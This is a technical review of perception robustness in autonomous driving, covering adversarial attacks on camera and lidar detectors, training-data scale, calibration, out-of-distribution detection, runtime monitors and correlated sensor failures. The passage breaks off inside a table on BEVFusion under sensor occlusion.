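maximise L(f(x + δ), y), with |δ_i| ≤ ε for every i

Here f is the network, x is the input and y is the correct label. Attackers who know the weights can calculate gradients as in training, but use them to change the input rather than the weights.

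Small changes to an image can have a large combined effect because an image has so many values. A BEVFusion image has 256 × 704 × 3, or 540,672, colour values. Suppose a network's score were a weighted sum of them, with every weight of size 0.001. Shifting each value by 0.01 in the direction that increases the score would raise it by about 5.4. Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically changing the score by about 0.007. Many real networks behave roughly like a weighted sum when the changes are small, so a detector can tolerate random noise well and still fail when an attacker chooses the changes.

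Lidar detectors have the same weakness. In *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026) attacked two older detectors and two newer ones. The table shows the percentage of average precision the detectors lost on nuScenes for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. The attacker knows the network's weights in the first three attacks but sees only its outputs in the last, a "black-box" attack.

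| Detector | mAP before attack | Points added | Points removed | Points shifted | Black-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars (older) | 35.9 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 23.9 | 1.0 |
| CenterPoint (older) | 58.0 | 21.9 | 31.7 | 85.8 | 0.9 |
| PillarNeSt (newer) | 66.9 | 54.8 | 41.1 | 38.9 | 0.4 |
| FocalFormer3D (newer) | 70.5 | 31.8 | 34.8 | 81.5 | 2.6 |

The newer detectors are far more accurate on clean data but about as vulnerable as the older ones. CenterPoint and FocalFormer3D, which divide space into small cells, lose most of their accuracy when an attacker shifts points. PointPillars and PillarNeSt, which sort points into vertical columns, cope better with shifts, but PillarNeSt loses more than half its accuracy when the attacker adds points. Added points can harm PointPillars because its encoder keeps only the largest value of each feature in a column, so a single new point can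 replace what the real points contributed.

Most of the induced errors are missed objects. Shifting laser points is about as effective against objects within 20 metres as against distant ones, although nearby objects have many more points. Chandorkar and colleagues think the detectors memorise the usual shapes and point densities of objects. Their results fit that explanation but don't test it directly.

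These attacks edit recorded data, which is easier than fooling a lidar on a street, and the black-box attack had almost no effect. However, an attacker may not need access to the target network. According to *LiDAR-SHIELD* (2026), earlier work found that adversarial examples made for one lidar architecture can also work on others.

### The dispute about scale

The argument that large, varied training sets solve much of this usually starts with CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. Earlier classifiers learned from ImageNet, about 1.3 million labelled photographs, and did badly on drawings of the same objects. An ImageNet-trained classifier with 68 percent accuracy on the photographs would be expected to get about 14 percent on the drawings in the ImageNet-Sketch test. CLIP gets 63 percent on the photographs and 42 percent on the drawings.

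Newer encoders do better still. *DINOv3* reports 79.0 percent on ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects at unusual angles and in unusual places, compared with 66.4 percent for DINOv2. Perception Encoder and SigLIP 2, two recent encoders trained on captioned images, score 80.2 and 78.6. A detector built on DINOv3 scores 65.6 mAP on COCO and 66.4 on COCO-O, which has the same classes under six kinds of shift. The two datasets contain different images, so the similar scores don't mean that the shifts have no effect. In *DINOv2* (2023), a small encoder trained on 142 million images had already reached 41.2 percent on ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 25.5 for a larger encoder from the first DINO generation, trained on ImageNet.

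*CNS-Bench* (2025) tests networks on shifts that grow stronger in steps. On familiar images, a network trained only on ImageNet scores 92 percent, ahead of one of the large CLIP models at 88. At the strongest step it falls to 80 percent, behind the CLIP model's 83.

Size alone does not explain such advantages. In the *Technical Report for the ICRA 2026 GOOSE 2D Fine-Grained Semantic Segmentation Challenge* (2026), which covers outdoor scenes, a DINOv3 encoder with 840 million weights scores 74.7, while a conventionally trained encoder with 3 billion scores 66.1.

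Sceptics reply that drawings were unfamiliar to ImageNet classifiers but not to CLIP, since the web is full of drawings. They attribute much of the apparent robustness to training data that already cover the test conditions. Three experiments help distinguish between the two explanations.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, retrained CLIP after removing 8.3 million training images that resembled ImageNet-Sketch more closely than any ImageNet photograph does. Its accuracy on the drawings fell only from 50.2 to 44.8 percent, so near-copies of the test images cannot be the main explanation for its performance. If they were, accuracy should have fallen to 14 percent.

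But millions of less similar drawings remained in the training set. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise drawings, paintings and other renditions, and used it to select 57 million web images that were almost all photographs. CLIP trained on these images classified 17.8 percent of renditions correctly, compared with 39.6 percent when it was trained on an equally large random sample of web images. The two versions did about equally well on photographs, so the missing renditions account for most of the difference.

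In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) mixed their own training sets, keeping the size roughly constant. The table shows accuracy on sketches.

| Training images | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|
| Almost only photographs | 19.5 |
| Photographs and other styles, but no sketches | 30.1 |
| Photographs and other styles, with sketches of the tested classes | 44.3 |

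Both sides are partly right. Variety in styles other than sketches accounts for 10.6 of the 24.8 points gained, and the sketches themselves account for the other 14.2. The split depends on the test, and for very crude drawings, variety in the other styles hardly helped.

*Stranger Things* also supports the sceptics. Gairola and colleagues compared models of similar size pretrained on different amounts of data, and the average gap on STRANGE-Bench grew with the data. It was 10.8 points for CLIP, with 400 million images, and 14.7 for OpenCLIP, with 2 billion. For three generations of DINO it rose from 19.3 to 21.5 to 23.9. Those generations also differ in training method, so the extra data may not have caused the increase, but it did not remove the gap. A larger web collection may simply contain more examples of the same familiar pairings, such as toasters next to microwaves.

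Larger models trained on the same data had a smaller gap. Between the smallest and largest models, the gap fell from 16.5 to 11.0 points for OpenCLIP, though the last increase in size helped little, and from 28.1 to 19.8 points for DINOv3.

Both explanations imply that a carmaker should collect examples of the conditions it can foresee. They differ about conditions that nobody has recorded. If robustness comes mainly from coverage, another billion ordinary images will help little with a rare kind of accident scene. The CLIP experiments tested picture styles, so applying their results to fog or a new camera position is an extrapolation. None of them involved retraining DINOv3 without a whole type of image, so they don't show how much of its advantage comes from coverage.

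### What training can repair

*Augmentation* is the easiest remedy. Engineers flip, crop, resize or recolour the training images, or paste new objects into them, in ways that should not change the correct label. They have to choose these changes carefully, because mirroring a "turn left" sign, for example, changes its meaning. In *Stranger Things*, flipping, cropping and resizing raised the small Co-DINO detector from 43.5 to 51.8 mAP on COCO, but the gap between typical and atypical scenes went from 8.7 to 9.2 points. Mosaic, which joins several images into one, cut that gap to 6.4 points, but mainly by making the detector worse on typical scenes.

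Gairola and colleagues therefore designed a pasting rule that targets the shortcut. The largest object in an image serves as the anchor a, and the rule chooses an object j to paste with probability

P(j | a) ∝ exp(β · A(a, j)), where A(a, j) = (1 − NPMI(a, j)) / 2 and β = 3.5

A is 1 for pairs that never occur together. Such a partner is about 11 times as likely to be chosen as one with an NPMI of 0.37. A final stage of training also includes some generated scenes with atypical pairs. The table shows the results for the fine-tuned DINOv3 classifier. The last column gives the classifier's results on real photographs from Objects365, which it was not fine-tuned on.

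| Training | Gap, COCO photographs | Gap, synthetic scenes | F1, atypical Objects365 scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard augmentation | 5.5 | 22.2 | 32.2 |
| Random pasting, real cut-outs | 3.7 | 4.3 | 33.7 |
| Random pasting, real and generated cut-outs | 4.1 | −0.7 | 32.2 |
| The same with the new rule | 3.9 | −0.8 | 32.3 |

Compared with standard augmentation, the new method reduces the gap by 1.6 points on photographs and 23.0 on synthetic scenes, a larger effect than it has on either of the study's two detectors. But randomly pasting the same cut-outs reduces the gaps by almost as much, 1.4 and 22.9 points, and randomly pasting only real cut-outs reduces the gap on photographs slightly more, by 1.8. The method adds more for the Co-DINO detector, where combining it with real cut-outs cuts the synthetic gap from 3.9 to 2.1 points and slightly raises overall accuracy, though the extra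 stage of training may explain part of this improvement. On Objects365, the classifier that had nearly eliminated the synthetic gap was no better at atypical scenes than one with standard training.

A simulator can provide the exact position of every object and have a child run out from behind a van a thousand times. Image generators can add variety that the simulator's designers did not model. But a network trained on artificial images may learn to rely on how they look, a shortcut that a better score on similar images will not reveal. Generated scenes also need labels, and if another network supplies them, its mistakes become part of the training data. The useful test of artificial data is whether it improves accuracy on real recordings of the same situation.

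Companies with many cars on the road can collect real failures instead. The cars save recordings of difficult moments, people or larger networks label them, and engineers retrain the model and check that it hasn't become worse in other situations. Larger fleets collect rare cases much faster. If a situation arises once per million kilometres and each car drives 200 kilometres a day, a thousand cars would need nearly 14 years to encounter it a thousand times, while a million cars would need five days.

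The cars also have to detect the failure, and missing a pedestrian doesn't trigger an alarm by itself. Indirect signs include hard braking, a human taking over, and conflicting camera and lidar readings. If a pedestrian first appears in the object list at 10 metres, software can also trace the person back through the recording and label the earlier frames in which the detector missed them.

Deliberate tests can direct the search. Wei and colleagues used simulated corruptions to pick out risky images, which works better than using the classifier's own confidence. The corruptions found 67 percent of the failures on screen photographs, compared with 58 percent from testing the fifth of images on which the classifier was least confident.

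A few new examples can help a lot. In the 2024 experiments by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, models that had already learned from many photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on them. But adding an unbalanced set of examples can lower accuracy. When Kempf and colleagues added sketches of only some classes to a varied training set, accuracy on sketches of the remaining classes fell from 30.1 to 28.1 percent. The model may have learned that a sketch always shows one of the classes it had seen sketched. With sketches of unrelated classes instead, accuracy rose to 36.9 percent. If a fleet records fog mainly on motorways, where there are almost no pedestrians, a detector trained on its data could similarly learn that fog means no pedestrians.

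## Can a perception module tell when it is wrong?

A car that could detect its own perception errors might be able to slow down before they caused harm, and it could save the right recordings for retraining. To warn of errors, the module can attach a confidence score to each output, or a separate check can raise an alarm when the input looks unlike the training data. Both methods become less reliable under distribution shift, when they are most needed.

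### Calibration

A model has good *calibration* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of the boxes to which a well-calibrated detector gives a confidence of 0.8, 80 percent are correct. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts the outputs into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin b with the share of correct outputs:

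ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |correct_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of outputs in the bin and n is the total. Suppose a detector outputs 1,000 boxes, which fall into two bins. The 600 boxes in the first bin have an average confidence of 0.9, and 80 percent are correct. The 400 in the second have an average confidence of 0.6, and 55 percent are correct. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08, or 8 percent.

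Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) point out in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that a low ECE doesn't make the confidence useful. In the example, 700 of the 1,000 boxes are correct. A detector that gave every box a confidence of 0.7 would have an ECE of zero, but nobody could use its confidence to tell correct boxes from incorrect ones.

Engineers can correct a model's confidence after training, using held-out labelled data. *Temperature scaling* divides the raw scores by a constant T before the softmax. With T = 2, the probability that the mattress on the road is a "vehicle" falls from 0.60 to 0.47. *Isotonic regression* fits a rising step function that maps the model's confidence to the observed share of correct outputs.

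Detectors need recalibration. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) reports calibration errors on nuScenes of 8.6 percent for a camera detector and 15.5 percent for a lidar detector. Isotonic regression cut the lidar detector's error to 9.9 percent with one correction for all ten classes, and to 1.9 percent with a separate correction for each class.

These figures cover only the boxes that a detector outputs. If it draws no box around a pedestrian, it reports no confidence score either, so even a perfectly calibrated detector can miss people. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) similarly concludes from earlier studies that recalibration can correct a detector's confidence scores in fog while its accuracy still falls, and that a confidence threshold chosen on familiar data does not guarantee a particular miss rate in other conditions.

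### Why confidence can be high far from the training data

Softmax confidence depends on the differences between raw scores. Ordinary training does nothing to keep these differences small for inputs unlike any in the training set, and Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that they can grow without limit. The theorem covers networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, its raw scores are a linear function of the input plus a constant:

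f(x) = Vx + a

If every value in an input x is multiplied by a growing factor α, the scaled input αx eventually enters a region that it never leaves, because the number of regions is finite. From then on the scores are αVx + a, and for almost any x the differences between them grow linearly with α. The softmax probability of one class therefore approaches 1.

In the mattress example, if the constants are zero and the region stays the same, tripling the input raises the probability of "vehicle" from 0.60 to 0.91, and multiplying the input by ten raises it to 0.9997. Temperature scaling doesn't prevent this, since a large enough α offsets any fixed T.

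Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't apply directly to real images, which can't move arbitrarily far from the training data because pixel values have a maximum. But the theorem does show that softmax confidence is high when an input lies far to one side of the boundaries between known classes, whether or not any training example lies nearby.

Some designs avoid high confidence on inputs far from the training data. A radial basis function network computes its scores from an input's distances to training examples, so it gives every class about the same probability when the input is far from all of them. Hein and colleagues also trained ordinary networks to have low confidence on noise images, which lowered the networks' confidence on unrelated photographs too. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023)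 proves that a suitably designed extra class can receive the probability that would otherwise go to the real classes when an input is far from the training data.

### What happens to calibration when conditions change

In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues tested ImageNet classifiers on 80 combinations of corruption and severity, and found that calibration got worse as the shift grew, whichever method they used. The median expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.102 for an ordinary network, 0.072 after temperature scaling, and 0.032 for an ensemble, which averages the outputs of several networks.

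Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared three older image classifiers with three newer ones, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA. The newer ones were underconfident on familiar images. ConvNeXt was right 86.2 percent of the time but had an expected calibration error of 0.094, compared with 0.038 for an older and less accurate Vision Transformer. As image corruption increased, calibration error rose for the older networks and fell for the newer ones.

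Temperature scaling can worsen calibration under shift if a network starts out underconfident. A shift usually raises confidence relative to accuracy, which partly offsets the underconfidence. Temperature scaling removes the initial underconfidence, so it probably removes this offset too. At the highest severity, EVA's ECE was 0.034 higher with temperature scaling than with no correction.

Pretraining seems to improve calibration under shift. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 classifiers for eight tasks with real shifts, such as new hospital scanners and wildlife cameras in new places. Classifiers that started from large pretrained encoders were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch, and ensembles of them gave the best results overall. But many methods that improved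 calibration under shift made it worse on familiar data, so developers may have to choose between the two.

The older pattern still holds for driving detectors. The table shows the calibration errors that Beemelmanns and colleagues measured on clean nuScenes data and the average errors they measured across ten kinds of corruption at three severities.

| Correction | Camera, clean | Camera, corrupted | Lidar, clean | Lidar, corrupted |
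|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 13.0 | 15.5 | 22.5 |
| Isotonic regression for each class | 3.0 | 7.4 | 1.9 | 7.1 |
| The same, adjusted for unfamiliar features | 3.0 | 7.2 | 1.8 | 6.9 |

Corruption nearly quadruples the error of the recalibrated lidar detector, but the error remains much lower than without a correction. The last row shows the method Beemelmanns and colleagues propose, which estimates how common an object's internal features were in training and adjusts the detector's confidence accordingly. It adds little in this table but helped more when a camera detector trained in Boston was tested in Singapore, where it cut the error from 5.1 to 3.6 percent.

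### Ensembles and Bayesian approximations

To build an ensemble, engineers train several networks from different random starting weights. Such networks tend to agree on ordinary test images and differ on corrupted ones, as D'Amour and colleagues found. An ensemble uses this disagreement as a measure of *epistemic uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about what the model has not learned, as opposed to noise in the data. If entropy measures how undecided a probability distribution is, then

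entropy of the average output = average entropy of the outputs + disagreement

Suppose two networks each assign the label "pedestrian" a probability of 0.5, perhaps because the image is blurred. Their average output has an entropy of 1 bit, and none of it comes from disagreement between the networks. If one network instead outputs 0.95 and the other 0.05, the average and its entropy are the same, but 0.71 bits of it come from disagreement. More training data could help in the second case but probably not in the first.

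Bayesian methods have the same aim. They assign a probability to every possible setting of the network's weights, given the training data, and average the resulting predictions, weighted by those probabilities. This is impractical for a large network, so engineers approximate it. Monte Carlo dropout, for example, runs one network several times, with a random set of its units switched off each time. Researchers also treat an ensemble as a rough sample of plausible networks. Ovadia and colleagues found that about five networks give most of the benefit.

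These methods depend on networks disagreeing where they are wrong, but the members of an ensemble share their training data and may rely on the same shortcuts. All five networks may then miss the person walking along a motorway, and the ensemble will report low uncertainty because they agree.

Ensembles are harder to use for detection, because software has to decide which boxes from different networks belong to the same object. Beemelmanns and colleagues tried an ensemble of six camera detectors. Its calibration error was 9.1 percent, against 8.6 for a single uncorrected detector, and mean average precision fell from 38.3 to 33.2. Merging the boxes often combined small objects that were close together, such as traffic cones. The success of ensembles in image classification therefore doesn't automatically carry over to detection.

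### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a point estimate with a range and guarantees how often the range will contain the true value. It works with any network. To find how far off a detector's distance estimates may be, engineers might run it on 99 labelled pedestrians, sort the errors by size and, for a 90 percent target, take the 90th smallest, say 1.2 metres. The module then reports each distance as its estimate plus or minus 1.2 metres. In general, for n errors and a target c, the rank is (n + 1) · c, rounded up.

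The guarantee holds if the next error is exchangeable with the 99 calibration errors, meaning that every ordering of the 100 errors is equally likely. The next error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90 percent chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case it is no larger than 1.2 metres.

Fog breaks the assumption. If it doubles every error, the range of plus or minus 1.2 metres contains the true distance only when the original error would have been at most 0.6 metres. Coverage then drops to the share of calibration errors within that limit, which is about 59 percent if those errors follow a bell curve around zero. The module still reports the same range and a 90 percent guarantee.

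Even without a shift, the guarantee holds only on average. If 80 percent of pedestrians appear by day, with 99 percent coverage, and the rest appear at night, with 54 percent coverage, the overall coverage is still 90 percent. Collecting separate calibration errors for day, night and fog solves this for conditions engineers have foreseen. The errors must also come from many different scenes, since consecutive video frames are not independent. If the detector misses a pedestrian, there is no estimated position to put a range around.

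### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

*OOD detection* tests whether an input resembles the training data, without checking the output. As *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) explains, a method computes a score s(x) for each input and flags the input as unfamiliar if the score reaches a threshold λ. The simplest score is low softmax confidence. Other methods measure distance in feature space. One of the best known, the Mahalanobis distance, compares an input's features z with the average features μ_c of each class c:

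s(x) = min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

The matrix Σ describes how the training features vary around their class averages, so a deviation counts more in directions where the features vary little. Nearest-neighbour methods instead use the distance to the closest training examples. Density methods fit a probability distribution to the features and flag inputs with low density.

These feature methods all rely on unfamiliar inputs ending up far from familiar ones in feature space. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, show how this can fail. They trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The task didn't require features that separate cats from dogs, and the two overlapped in feature space. The Mahalanobis score ranked a random dog as more unfamiliar than a random familiar image only 54 percent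 of the time. This probability, called the AUROC, would be 50 percent with random guessing.

*Sparsity as a Key* (Oh, Shin and Kim, 2026) compares 13 methods for detecting unfamiliar images with an ImageNet classifier. It sets each method's threshold so that 95 percent of familiar images pass, then measures how many unfamiliar images also pass. Unfamiliar images are called "near" if they resemble the ImageNet classes and "far" if they don't.

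| Method | Near images accepted | Far images accepted | Average over five test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 82% | 52% | 64% |
| Nearest neighbours | 70% | 32% | 47% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 66% | 30% | 44% |
| Activation patterns (new method) | 65% | 25% | 41% |

The new method had the best average of the 13 methods, but it still accepted two fifths of the unfamiliar images. On a different classifier, the Swin Transformer, it accepted 44 percent, and a variant of the Mahalanobis method accepted fewer, at 41 percent.

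Pretrained encoders have improved these results. In *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) used DINOv2 with nearest neighbours and no further training. At the same kind of threshold, DINOv2 accepted 29.3 percent of unfamiliar images, compared with 54.2 percent for an encoder trained on captions. These figures aren't directly comparable with those in the table because the test images differ. Ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet made DINOv2 worse on three of the four test sets, perhaps because it weakened features that the ImageNet classes don't need.

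In these tests, "unfamiliar" images are those outside the classes of ImageNet, but DINOv2's much larger training set probably contained many similar ones. The tests may still be a good enough guide to cases like a mattress on the road, which is missing from the detector's classes but appears in images on the web. They are weaker evidence about scenes that are also new to the encoder, and neither study used driving data.

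Larger models also still make some errors. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which gives it information that no real monitor has. Even with the largest DINOv2 encoder, the classifier's AUROC on a difficult test set was more than 5 points short of perfect. They call this error irreducible, but they tried only linear classifiers, and a more flexible one might find differences that a linear one misses.

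### An unusual input is not the same as a wrong output

Li and colleagues argue that neither confidence-based nor feature-based methods measure whether an input comes from a different distribution. Confidence-based methods measure doubt about which known label is right, and feature-based methods measure distance from familiar examples. ImageNet photographs that show several objects make a classifier uncertain even though they are familiar. Many unfamiliar images get high confidence, and across 14 networks, confidence-based methods accepted more than 60 percent of them as familiar on average.

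They also find limits in the usual remedies. Disagreement between plausible networks shrinks as familiar data grows and would vanish with unlimited data, even though unfamiliar objects would still exist. An extra "anything else" class works only when its training examples resemble the inputs the model later receives. Training a network to give uncertain predictions on a collection of outside images improved detection of new classes in most of their tests, but it lowered accuracy on shifted images of known classes by over 10 points.

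*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang et al., 2022) proves that OOD detection is not learnable in general without assumptions about the unfamiliar data. One reason is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. If a poster of a pedestrian produces the same image as a real pedestrian, every detector has to treat the two alike. Practical methods therefore rely on assumptions about what unfamiliar inputs will look like, and those assumptions may be reasonable for one kind of shift but wrong for another.

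Even a perfect OOD detector would not reliably detect errors, because the domain of competence that Sinha and colleagues describe doesn't have the same boundary as the training data. A perception module may correctly locate a pedestrian in a carnival costume and miss a half-hidden one on a clear day. Li and colleagues therefore recommend that developers decide whether a model should cope with a shift or flag it; for light fog, coping is usually better.

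### Monitors that look for mistakes

A *runtime monitor* checks a deployed model without labels and raises an alarm when the model's output should not be trusted. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) sorts the early work into three families, one of which is uncertainty estimation, including out-of-distribution (OOD) detection.

Another family of monitors learns from past failures. In some, a second network takes the detector's internal features and learns from labelled examples to predict whether the detector will do badly on an image, or where it has probably missed an object. Others use records of past performance at each location. One system used a robot's earlier visits to a location to estimate how well it would detect pedestrians there, and allowed the robot to drive itself only where the predicted performance was good. These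 monitors predict errors directly, but they rely on future failures resembling past ones, and distribution shift can also degrade the second network.

The remaining methods look for inconsistencies. If one camera of a stereo pair shows a pedestrian and the other doesn't, or a tracked pedestrian disappears for a few frames, one of the outputs is probably wrong. These checks need no examples of failure, but they can't catch errors that are consistent. For example, the phantom object that stayed ahead of a nuScenes car for 19 seconds would pass a check for sudden changes.

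A monitor can also watch more than the perception module. Sinha and colleagues argue that it should use information from the whole system to predict whether the robot's decisions will go wrong, since many perception errors have no effect on them. (What a controller should do after an alarm is a matter for a later section.)

### Most alarms about rare events are false

Suppose a monitor flags 95 percent of unfamiliar frames and 5 percent of familiar ones, and 1 frame in 10,000 is unfamiliar. In a million frames, it flags 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and 49,995 of the 999,900 familiar ones. About 0.2 percent of its 50,090 alarms are correct.

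At ten frames a second, that is a false alarm every two seconds on average. For half of its alarms to be right, the monitor could flag only about one in 10,500 familiar frames. A detection rate of 95 percent is also optimistic. At the same false-alarm rate, the best method in the comparison by Oh and colleagues flags 59 percent of unfamiliar images, so about 0.1 percent of its alarms would be right.

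The AUROC doesn't reflect this problem because it doesn't depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are. If half of all frames were unfamiliar, 95 percent of the same monitor's alarms would be right. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) therefore recommends precision-recall curves when unfamiliar inputs are rare, since precision is the share of alarms that are right. The test set also needs a realistic share of unfamiliar inputs, because too many would make the measured precision far too high.

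Combining frames helps, as it did for the pedestrian detector. Each alarm multiplies the odds that the scene is unfamiliar by 0.95/0.05, or 19. If the condition lasts and the frames are independent, three alarms in a row raise the probability to 41 percent and four raise it to 93 percent. As with that detector, extra alarms add little if the same false alarm recurs. The starting probability also matters. On a foggy morning when 1 frame in 10 is unfamiliar, a single alarm is right 68 percent of the time.

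### Can vision-language models recognise that they can't see?

A system that warns its driver of poor visibility, as Tesla's does, has to judge how much its sensors can detect. *ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability in vision-language models with about 13,000 multiple-choice questions about real recordings, many made in fog, rain, sleet or snow. The models receive a camera image and pictures of the lidar and radar data. Some questions ask whether an object is fully, partly or not at all observable with a given sensor, which sensor shows it best, or whether the sensors agree. Others ask for a suitable action or whether a proposed path is safe. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

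| Model | What the sensors can see | Cautious action | Safety of a path |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 41.9 | 92.2 | 54.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.7 | 99.8 | 72.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 41.4 | 99.8 | 79.2 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 14.3 | 99.6 | 42.5 |

The high scores for cautious action are probably not evidence that the models noticed the poor visibility. Alpamayo, NVIDIA's driving model, chose the cautious action almost every time but got most questions about visibility wrong. A model could do well on the questions about action by always answering "slow down", even though a car that did this would be of little use.

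Yan and colleagues attribute the weak results to bad weather, but their figures for the two best-known models don't fit that explanation well. When asked how observable an object was, GPT-5 was right 39.6 percent of the time in normal weather, 37.8 percent in fog and 53.6 percent in sleet. Gemini was right slightly more often in fog than in normal weather. These models may have trouble judging observability in any weather, or reading pictures of lidar and radar data, which were probably rare in their training data. GPT-5 did worst on radar, where it was right 35.3 percent of the time, compared with about 33 percent for guessing among the three levels.

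AI models helped produce the answers. Two open models, one of them Qwen3-VL-32B, drafted the labels and questions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro refined them before people checked them. All three models were also tested, so their scores may be too high. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, which may do better.

Training on the task helps considerably. Yan and colleagues took a small open model that scored 43.7 percent on the visibility questions and trained it on similar questions from the same dataset, first in normal weather and then in bad weather. Its score rose to 65.3 percent, higher than any other model they tested, but it still misjudged about a third of the cases.

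## Do extra sensors and adaptation during use make estimates more reliable?

When fog hides a pedestrian from a car's cameras, a sensor that works differently may still detect the person. Adding sensors can help the car's perception network cope with conditions missing from its training data, and so can letting the network adjust itself while the car is driving. Either method can also make the network's estimates worse.

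### What each sensor measures

A camera measures the colour and brightness of the light that arrives from each direction. Software can use these measurements to read a sign or tell a cyclist from a pedestrian, but it has to infer distance from them. Darkness, glare, fog and dirt on the lens reduce what the camera can record.

A lidar times the echoes of its own laser pulses, so it works at night. An echo from 30 metres away arrives after 200 billionths of a second, and a timing error of one billionth shifts the point by 15 centimetres. *AD²* (2026) notes that lidar is poor at detecting dark and mirror-like objects. Fog weakens the pulse on the way out and again on the way back. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, simulate this with

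remaining strength = exp(−2σr), visibility = 3.912 / σ

where r is the distance to the object and σ measures how dense the fog is. With a visibility of 100 metres, the echo from a car 50 metres away has 2 percent of its clear-air strength. Possenti and colleagues use the formula to grade simulated fog, not to predict the range of a real lidar.

Radar measures an object's distance and how fast it is approaching by sending out radio waves about 4 millimetres long, which pass through fog far better than light does. Metal reflects these waves strongly, while wood is almost transparent to them. According to *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025), radar performs well in fog, where cameras and lidar do poorly, but its resolution is too low for detailed classification. Echoes that bounce off other surfaces can also create ghost objects. Water and dirt on the radar's cover weaken the signal, so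 *AD²* overstates when it describes radar as independent of the weather.

### When two sensors fail together

Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 1 percent of pedestrians, and the car responds if either detects one. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01 percent. If the same fog causes every miss, both sensors miss the same people, and the joint rate is still 1 percent. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, analyse the cases in between. For a miss rate p and a correlation ρ between the misses,

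P(both miss) = p² + ρ · p · (1 − p)

| Correlation between misses | Pedestrians both sensors miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 0.01 | 0.02% |
| 0.1 | 0.11% |
| 0.6 | 0.60% |
| 1 | 1% |

Weather can produce such a correlation by itself. Suppose 5 percent of pedestrians appear in fog, and each sensor misses 10 percent of them and about 0.53 percent of the rest. Each sensor's average is still 1 percent. Even if the misses are independent within each kind of weather, the two sensors miss the same pedestrian in 0.053 percent of cases, five times the rate if misses were independent overall. In fog, they miss the same pedestrian in 1 percent of cases.

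Some causes have nothing to do with weather. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives the example of radar and lidar software both failing to separate a stationary object from the background. Possenti and colleagues point to software and calibration faults. Software faults can delay data before the sensors' outputs are combined. At 50 km/h, a delay of 0.8 seconds puts a stationary object 11 metres from its true position. If a calibration fault occurs because a lidar's mounting turns by one degree, objects 50 metres away appear almost 90 centimetres too far to one side, although each sensor still seems to work normally.

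The networks that process sensor data can also make the same errors. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of image classifiers and found correlations of 0.57 to 0.74 between their mistakes. Changing one network's architecture made almost no difference. Training the two networks on separate data lowered the correlation from 0.71 to 0.58 on handwritten letters. These were small networks classifying the same images, so the figures don't carry over to a camera and a radar, but they show that using two networks doesn't guarantee independent errors.

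Proving that subsystems are independent also takes a great deal of data. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that showing directly that a perception system is safer than a human driver would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled frames. Two independent subsystems would cut this to 52 million, but a correlation of just 0.01 between them would raise it to 37 billion. Proving that the correlation is low enough to ignore takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. Engineers therefore have to rely partly on arguments about physics and design.

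Responding to either sensor also increases false alarms. If each sensor independently raises a false alarm in 2 percent of empty frames, the pair does so in about 4 percent. Requiring both to agree nearly eliminates false alarms but raises the miss rate to about 2 percent. With three independent sensors and a majority vote, misses fall to 0.03 percent and false alarms to 0.12 percent.

### A damaged sensor that keeps transmitting

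Most research detectors that use several sensors merge the data inside one network instead of taking a vote among the sensors. The later layers of BEVFusion, for example, were trained to use merged camera and lidar features on recordings in which both sensors worked. If the lidar then delivers bad data in the usual format, the network still uses it.

Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion*, tested the model on nuScenes after blurring parts of the camera images to imitate a soiled lens or removing 90 percent of the laser points at random.

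| Input to BEVFusion | mAP |
|---|---|
| Cameras only | 35.6 |
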